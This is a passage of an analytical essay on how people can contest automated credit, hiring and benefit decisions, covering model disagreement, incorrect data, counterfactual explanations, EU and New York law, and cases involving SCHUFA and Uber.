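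Rudin's case for readable models rests on the Rashomon effect, the existence of many models that are about equally accurate. These models can differ because of arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, and can decide the same person's case differently. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the fairness problem with a prisoner who is denied parole because of one model's prediction when an equally good model would support releasing him. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) argued that people who receive such conflicting predictions should be able to contest them.

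Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. If approval is the right decision given the evidence, 60 models are wrong about her. If refusal is right, 40 are wrong. In general,

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares.

This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender had no good reason to prefer the model it used. The 60 models that refuse her are either all right or all wrong. Counting them does not show which, so it does not follow that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. She can argue that the lender has no firm basis for refusing her, but she has not shown that it should approve her.

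Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend the more cautious remedy of having a person look at cases where the models disagree strongly. They measure disagreement with the *conflict ratio*, the share of models in the minority, which runs from 0 when all the models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. In their experiments, a few hundred models were enough for a reasonable estimate, provided the researchers varied the training data as well as the settings.

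They also compared more than two million simple decision trees on data about reoffending. About 52% of people got a different prediction from at least one tree. That figure includes people for whom only one tree differed, so far fewer would have a strong argument for overturning a decision.

A court or regulator would also have to decide which models are "equally good". In an experiment on US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was right 77.6% of the time. A lender could reasonably reply that a model that is right 68% of the time gives little reason to doubt one that is right 78% of the time.

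Lenders may be able to remove some disagreements between models. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) describes a procedure that adjusts two models until their estimates for individuals agree. But estimates of 79% and 81% are close and still fall on opposite sides of an 80% cut-off.

If a loan officer makes the final decision, disagreement between models may not change the result. A lender could test this with the method in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions that randomly showed reviewers the score from one of two equally accurate models.

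### Incorrect data and neglected facts

An applicant has the strongest case for overturning a decision when it was based on incorrect data. If the woman with a missed payment on her file proves that she paid on time, she qualifies under the lender's own scorecard. The lender could object only by arguing that the scorecard is unreliable, which would undermine the original refusal too.

Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see the data the lender used and to have limited "what-if" access, which would let them try different inputs and see the result. Some errors don't change the decision. If the only mistake in an applicant's file were an incorrect income figure, and correcting it raised her score from 40 to 43, the lender would still refuse her.

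The data may also be correct but incomplete. Perhaps she did miss the payment, but only because her bank's system failed, and she paid the next morning. The scorecard has nowhere to record this. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact *overruling evidence* if considering it would reverse the decision. They compare it to the early drafts a student accused of cheating might show a professor. They prove that, on average, the best possible predictions from more information are wrong no more often than the best possible predictions from less. Overruling evidence is often the closest an applicant can get to showing that she would have repaid.

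It is also difficult to use. The lender has no model that includes bank failures, so the applicant has to persuade someone that her bank's failure matters enough to change the result. The proof also assumes that the lender has the extra information about everyone, but applicants will volunteer only the facts that help them. A careful lender would have to check those facts and allow for what applicants leave out.

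### Which mistakes counterfactuals reveal

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They think evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to justify reviewing a decision. Counterfactual explanations can meet that standard, depending on what went wrong.

Counterfactual explanations are most useful for challenging discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, lost out on low-skilled service jobs because of personality tests. A counterfactual showing that he would have got an interview with a better test result would have supported his complaint. He would still have had to show that the result reflected his illness and that the illness had little bearing on the work.

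A single counterfactual can miss discrimination. A model that rejects a black woman might also reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of three characteristics takes seven counterfactuals, and checking ten takes 1,023.

A model can also apply a generally sound pattern to someone it does not fit. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that his risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern makes sense, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him a reason to object, but only if he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

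Counterfactuals are a poor way to find clerical errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debts for a mortgage applicant, she will notice only if the counterfactual happens to state a debt level she already meets. Showing her the file is easier and more reliable.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the system. The refused applicant could ask what would have happened if she hadn't missed the payment, or if she had been born in the country. This would prevent the lender from choosing only the counterfactuals that suited it. The number of questions has to be limited because people could otherwise use the answers to reconstruct the model, infer private information or learn to game the system. The researchers leave open how much cost would be acceptable.

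*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a similar right to test a system and reviews 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, claimants who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart cautions that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases get that far, and does not show that access causes success. The way cases were classified may also have widened the gap. A borderline case counted as having partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such claimants probably have stronger cases anyway.

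### The reply from defenders of explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so their proofs do not affect the use of explanations to detect it, which is one of their best uses. If an explanation shows that a lender would have approved an applicant had she been born in the country, she does not need to prove that she would have repaid the loan. The refusal may be unlawful even if the model estimated her risk correctly.

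Comparing outcomes between groups may not expose this. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) examined credit models adjusted to produce fairer outcomes. On the German credit data, three adjustment methods left nearly 90% of people with a prediction that counted as fair but that the model had reached in a way that depended on their group. The test relies on the models' explanations being consistent, so poor explanations would make its results unreliable.

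Defenders can also reply that an explanation helps people find what to check. An applicant with access to a file of 300 entries may not know which ones to check, but if the reason given is "missed payment", she can look for that entry.

Reasons can also help someone who has no grounds to challenge a refusal. Knowing why she was refused helps her plan, which is part of what Vredenburgh means by informed self-advocacy. Huang and Grote add that relying entirely on experts to check systems would leave individuals with no agency. These are good arguments for giving reasons, but giving reasons does not necessarily make a lender's decisions open to challenge.

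### What EU law already provides

EU law already gives borrowers some access to all three kinds of evidence, though very little to disagreement between models.

| Evidence | Existing rules | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | Rights to see and correct personal data; lenders must use accurate information | A clear right to test changed inputs |
| Neglected facts | Rights to give one's own view and request a review | A standard for when new facts must change the result |
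| Disagreement between models | AI Act rules on reporting accuracy, from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring | A clear right for the applicant to be told |

The consumer credit directive goes furthest in giving people grounds to challenge a decision. Article 18, as reprinted in Lawplayer's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), requires lenders to appropriately verify the information they use and keep a record of it. They may not base an assessment only on a borrower's credit history, so an applicant could object if a missed payment was all the lender considered. If a lender refuses someone after an automated assessment, it must tell them about their right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

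Borrowers depend on national law for these rights because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private lender. If a country is late in writing the directive into its law, borrowers there may have to rely on the GDPR. In October 2026 the European Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its credit rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

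Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's rights to an explanation and to contest automated decisions should cover what-if access and disagreement between models. What-if access has some support in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, where the CJEU suggested that a company could explain a result by saying how different data would have changed it. But such an explanation does not let the applicant choose which changes to try. For disagreement between models, Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on the GDPR's non-binding preamble, which calls for measures to minimise the risk of errors.

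Frohnapfel and colleagues find a firmer basis in the AI Act, which refers to a system's accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider could argue from this wording that figures for groups are enough. The information would go to authorities and deployers, and the researchers accept that checking the conflict ratio for each applicant goes beyond deployers' current duties.

### What a court would have to decide

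Suppose the applicant sues the lender after learning that 40 of 100 comparable models would have approved her. The court would have to decide whether "meaningful information about the logic involved" covers models the lender did not use. If it does, the court would also have to decide which models count as comparable, how much disagreement among them matters, and whether a lender that trained only one model must train others.

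Even if she won on all of these points, she might not get the loan. Article 18 lets a lender grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. Disagreement between models does not indicate that, so a court would probably find it easier to order a new review than an approval. Her case would be stronger if the lender had relied on incorrect data. If the lender removes the false entry and its own scorecard then gives her 65 points, it can hardly say that its assessment is still against her.

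If a decision neglected a relevant fact, the result would depend on what the review must include. Suppose the applicant sends a letter from her bank confirming that its payment system failed. A court could require the reviewer to consider the letter and explain why it did or did not change the decision. If the reviewer were allowed to just rerun the scorecard, she would get 40 points again, because the scorecard has nowhere to enter the letter.

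## Whether organisations give usable explanations in practice

A right to an explanation is of little use to a refused loan applicant if the lender ignores her request or sends a generic description of its software. Court cases show what some people received when they asked, but these people are not a representative sample because they knew their rights and persisted for years. In a Dutch survey from 2026, nearly two in five people did not know that they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision.

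### What people asked for and what they got

Metikoš and Ausloos, in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2024), reviewed cases on the GDPR's right to an explanation from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. According to Mike's summary in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026), the rulings consistently required an explanation to address the particular decision and help the person contest it. They also held that a company cannot withhold an explanation entirely because of trade secrets, though it may leave out details. A person may need those details to find a mistake.

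National courts disagreed about which decisions the right to an explanation covers. Some applied it only to decisions that software makes alone, which lets a company avoid explaining by saying that a person decided. In 2021, when drivers asked an Amsterdam court for access to the logic behind their dismissals, Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that staff then decided. Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021), and the drivers did not contest this one, so they got no explanation. Another ride-hailing company, Ola, had to explain a decision that the court considered fully automated.

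According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, an appeal court took a broader view in 2023 and treated several of the platforms' practices as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud. Uber and Ola argued that explaining their fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help drivers evade them. The court found their refusal to explain disproportionate, given the harm that unexplained dismissals did to drivers, as Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner* (2023) reports. Turner, a barrister, had advised the drivers' lawyer.

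Mike describes several other cases in which regulators objected to what a company had done or disclosed.

| Company | What the regulator objected to | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi, Finland, 2019 | The lender automatically refused people because of their age | It must explain the logic, its role in the assessment and the consequences |
| CaixaBank, Spain, 2021 | The bank did not properly tell customers about the profiles it built | Staff made the decisions, so they were not automated, but the bank was still at fault |
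| Klarna, Sweden, 2022 | The privacy notice only listed the kinds of data the bank used | It must also state which circumstances always lead to a refusal |

In a decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), Austria's data protection authority found that a company had not even properly told a man whether it made automated decisions about him.

Metikoš (2025) argues in *A Procedural Sedative* that companies that answer can still choose an explanation that placates people without helping them challenge anything. He adds that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. That seems too strong, because the CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied". But he is right that people have no independent way to check. Most of these disputes were about whether a company had said anything specific, so nobody tested whether an explanation was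 true.

### Seven years for one credit score

The woman whose complaint about SCHUFA led to the CJEU's 2023 ruling had applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although her file contained no missed payments. She asked which data had produced the score and how much each counted. SCHUFA sent her a standard list of the types of data it used.

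In 2020, the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse decided that the credit agency SCHUFA had adequately explained a woman's credit score. A court in Wiesbaden disagreed in November 2025, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The court held that SCHUFA must identify the data it used about her, explain why those data help predict repayment, and state whether her neighbourhood affected the score. SCHUFA must also rank the factors by influence, describe how changes to her data would alter the result, and explain why 85.96% counted as high risk, but it can keep its formula secret.

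That is far more useful than a list of data types. She could check the most important entries first and object to a factor that seemed irrelevant, but she could not recalculate her score without the formula. The ruling came more than seven years after she asked, too late to help her get the loan. It left the authority to decide how to make SCHUFA comply, and the court allowed appeals.

Other German courts reached conflicting results even after the CJEU's 2025 ruling on explanations. In April of that year LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, ordered a credit agency to explain which data affected a customer's score, how, and with what weight. It held that trade secrecy was no defence. Less than four weeks earlier LG München II, another Bavarian regional court, had dismissed a claim for similar information. It found that there had been no automated decision and that the agency could rely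 on trade secrecy.

The disagreement is partly about proof. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes higher regional courts that require specific evidence that the score determined the decision, while a court in Leipzig accepted a risk of this as enough. Applicants rarely have evidence that the score was decisive, because it is in the lender's files.

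### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

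Much of the case concerned the lack of human involvement, but the authority also found that Uber had not sufficiently informed drivers about its automated decisions. It based this finding on Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The authority did not decide what Uber should tell a driver who asks why he lost his account. The fine therefore gives companies a strong reason to disclose automated decisions, but little guidance on how to explain a particular decision.

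Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The Amsterdam court had accepted Uber's account of human review in 2021 because nobody contested it, whereas the authority could investigate for itself. The fine suggests that people have a better chance of testing a company's account if a regulator investigates for them. It does not prove that Uber misled the court, because the two cases involved different drivers and partly different kinds of deactivation.

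Such investigations are slow, and few end in a fine. CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint in 2020, notes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber had already been fined €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers. Uber is still contesting that fine too. Only 0.03% of Dutch cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The article also cites an analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

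### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The audit compares how often the software favours different groups. If it recommends 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. A rejected woman can learn from the results how the software treats women in general, but not why it gave her a low score.

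For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required postings. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

Most of these employers may still have been obeying the law. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including those of staff. Each employer judges for itself whether the rules apply. If an employer posts nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it has no such software, uses the software in a way the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. One possible reason is that employers with worse results decided that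 the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers do publish can be hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also exclude some past data if they disclose the exclusion.

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the city agency responsible had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". According to the comptroller's statement, which the local site 100 Percent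 Bronx (2025) republished, the agency had particular trouble finding breaches where employers did not disclose that they used AI. The students had met a similar obstacle.

The agency has since gained money and staff and is enforcing the laws it oversees more aggressively, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Extra inspectors would achieve more if they knew which employers to inspect. The city could, for example, require software companies to report which New York employers use their hiring tools, instead of relying on employers to identify themselves.

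### Public registers and credit letters

Registers of the algorithms that governments use have a similar weakness. State auditors criticised New York City in 2026 for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that could mean agencies are reporting more fully or just using more AI.

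In the UK, central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. More than a year earlier, 32 of the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey were already using AI. The figures are not directly comparable, because not every AI tool needs a record, but they suggest that some records were missing.

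People can sometimes get information that an agency has not volunteered. In India, the Central Information Commission and the High Courts have ordered disclosure of computerised criteria, with an exception for commercial confidentiality, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But people have to know or suspect that a system exists before they can ask about it.

American credit notices largely avoid this problem, because lenders must give reasons to applicants they refuse whether or not they used an algorithm. But the notices are private letters, so outsiders cannot easily count how many are specific or true. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had told lenders with complex models to test and validate their methods for choosing reasons. This suggests that some lenders had been sending reasons without adequately checking them. There seems to be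 little public research on whether applicants understand these letters or use them to correct mistakes.

### The deployer owes the explanation and the provider has the evidence

Even a lender that wants to explain a decision honestly may be unable to. Suppose it buys a scoring product from a software company, and the product uses another company's language model to read applicants' bank statements. The model misreads a reversed charge as a missed payment, and the product gives the applicant 40 points.

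She asks the lender why it refused her. The lender has her bank statements and the score but does not know how one led to the other, so it asks the software company. The software company can see that "missed payment" took 25 points off her score. To find out where the missed payment came from, it needs the model's output for her statements and the instructions it gave the model. If it did not keep them, it could run the statements again, but the model's developer may have replaced the model. The new version might read the charge correctly, so nobody could reproduce the mistake.

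| Company | What it has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Her application, her statements and the score | How the product calculated the score |
| Software company | The points table, the cut-off and the instructions to the model | Saved copies of what the model wrote, and the version it used |
| Model developer | The model and its version history | Any knowledge that the output affected a loan |

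*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot and Jankov, 2026) reports that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that turned its output into a decision. A system may also behave differently a few months after a company tests it.

The contract between the companies determines how much the lender can find out. If it only requires the software company to supply a score, that company can refuse to investigate or cite trade secrets. The law does not always make up for a weak contract. In Colorado, for example, a deployer need not pass on technical details that the developer has not supplied. A careful lender would therefore require the software company to save the model version, instructions and intermediate results for each decision, and to help with complaints by a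 fixed deadline. Small lenders may lack the bargaining power to insist on this.

In other cases, the provider may owe the explanation while the deployer has the evidence. In 2021 an Austrian man asked a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order retailer had requested two years earlier. A lower court ruled for him because retailers could use such scores to refuse customers the option of paying later. In June 2026 Austria's top administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that ruling. It held that the agency owed him an explanation only if there had been an actual decision about him, which the lower court had not established. A person in his position may first have to find out from the retailer what it did with the score.

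### Organisations' objections

Explaining individual decisions costs money. SCHUFA answers about 320,000 inquiries a day. If one in a thousand led to a request for an explanation, and staff spent an hour on each request, the company would need 40 full-time employees to answer them. It would probably automate the explanations instead, and would then have to check that they were accurate.

Companies can also fairly complain that they do not know what counts as a sufficient explanation. SCHUFA's regulator accepted the company's answer in 2020, but a court rejected the same answer in 2025. The Dutch authority did not open a consultation on a draft about the right to an explanation until April 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which Austria's social affairs ministry published to help companies give explanations, says that even the meaning of "AI system" is legally unclear.

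Companies also fear that explanations will help people game their systems, but this doesn't have to stop them from explaining a decision. Uber could tell a suspended driver which trip looked suspicious without revealing how long a detour must be for its software to flag the trip. The driver could then explain that he took the detour because a road was closed.

### Explanations that led to changes

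SCHUFA itself is the clearest example of a company changing its system. In April 2025 it announced a new score that uses 12 criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. Each criterion has a published number of points, so people can calculate their own score. This is close to what Rudin recommends. PwC Legal notes that the reform addresses concerns about transparency that grew after the CJEU's rulings. SCHUFA may also have had commercial reasons, since the new score might cost less to explain when the points table already contains most of the explanation.

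A case from Arkansas shows how an explanation can expose mistakes. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many had their hours cut. Some of them sued. The Verge reported in 2018 that, according to evidence from the lawsuit, a software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes, and an error in how the system handled cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for hundreds of people. Nobody could have found either error from a letter that only gave the new number of hours. It took lawyers and expert testimony to find them. A court later struck down the state's rule because the state had not given proper notice of it.

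### How to measure whether the duties work

Regulators tend to count complaints, fines and published documents, which are weak evidence of whether explanations help people. A regulator could start by measuring coverage, choosing employers or lenders at random and inspecting their software instead of waiting for them to disclose it. If 60 of the 200 employers inspected used a hiring tool subject to the law, and only 12 of those 60 had posted an audit, coverage would be 20%. Researchers who searched only for posted audits would miss the other 48 employers.

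It could also have volunteers request explanations of real decisions, then record how many get an answer, how long it takes and whether the answer refers to their own data. To test whether people understand the letters, it could ask them which entry on their file they would check first. It could rerun the model to check whether the reasons were accurate.

The most useful measure is how many wrong decisions the explanations help to correct. Suppose a lender randomly sends 10,000 refused applicants one of two letters. One gives "payment record" as the reason, while the other gives the date of the missed payment and the company that reported it. Auditors check a random sample of files from each group to estimate how many refusals depended on a false entry. The lender can then compare how many of those refusals were corrected in each group.

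| | Letter with the general reason | Letter with the exact entry |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refusals that depended on a false entry | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who complained | 150 | 200 |
| Refusals reversed because of a false entry | 10 | 40 |
| Share of these mistakes corrected | 10% | 40% |

The auditors' estimate of 100 mistakes lets a regulator see that 90 went uncorrected when the lender used the general letter. Without that estimate, the lender could present ten reversals among 5,000 refusals as proof that it rarely makes mistakes. Even with the exact letter, 60 mistakes went uncorrected, so the lender would also need to check entries itself before refusing anyone.
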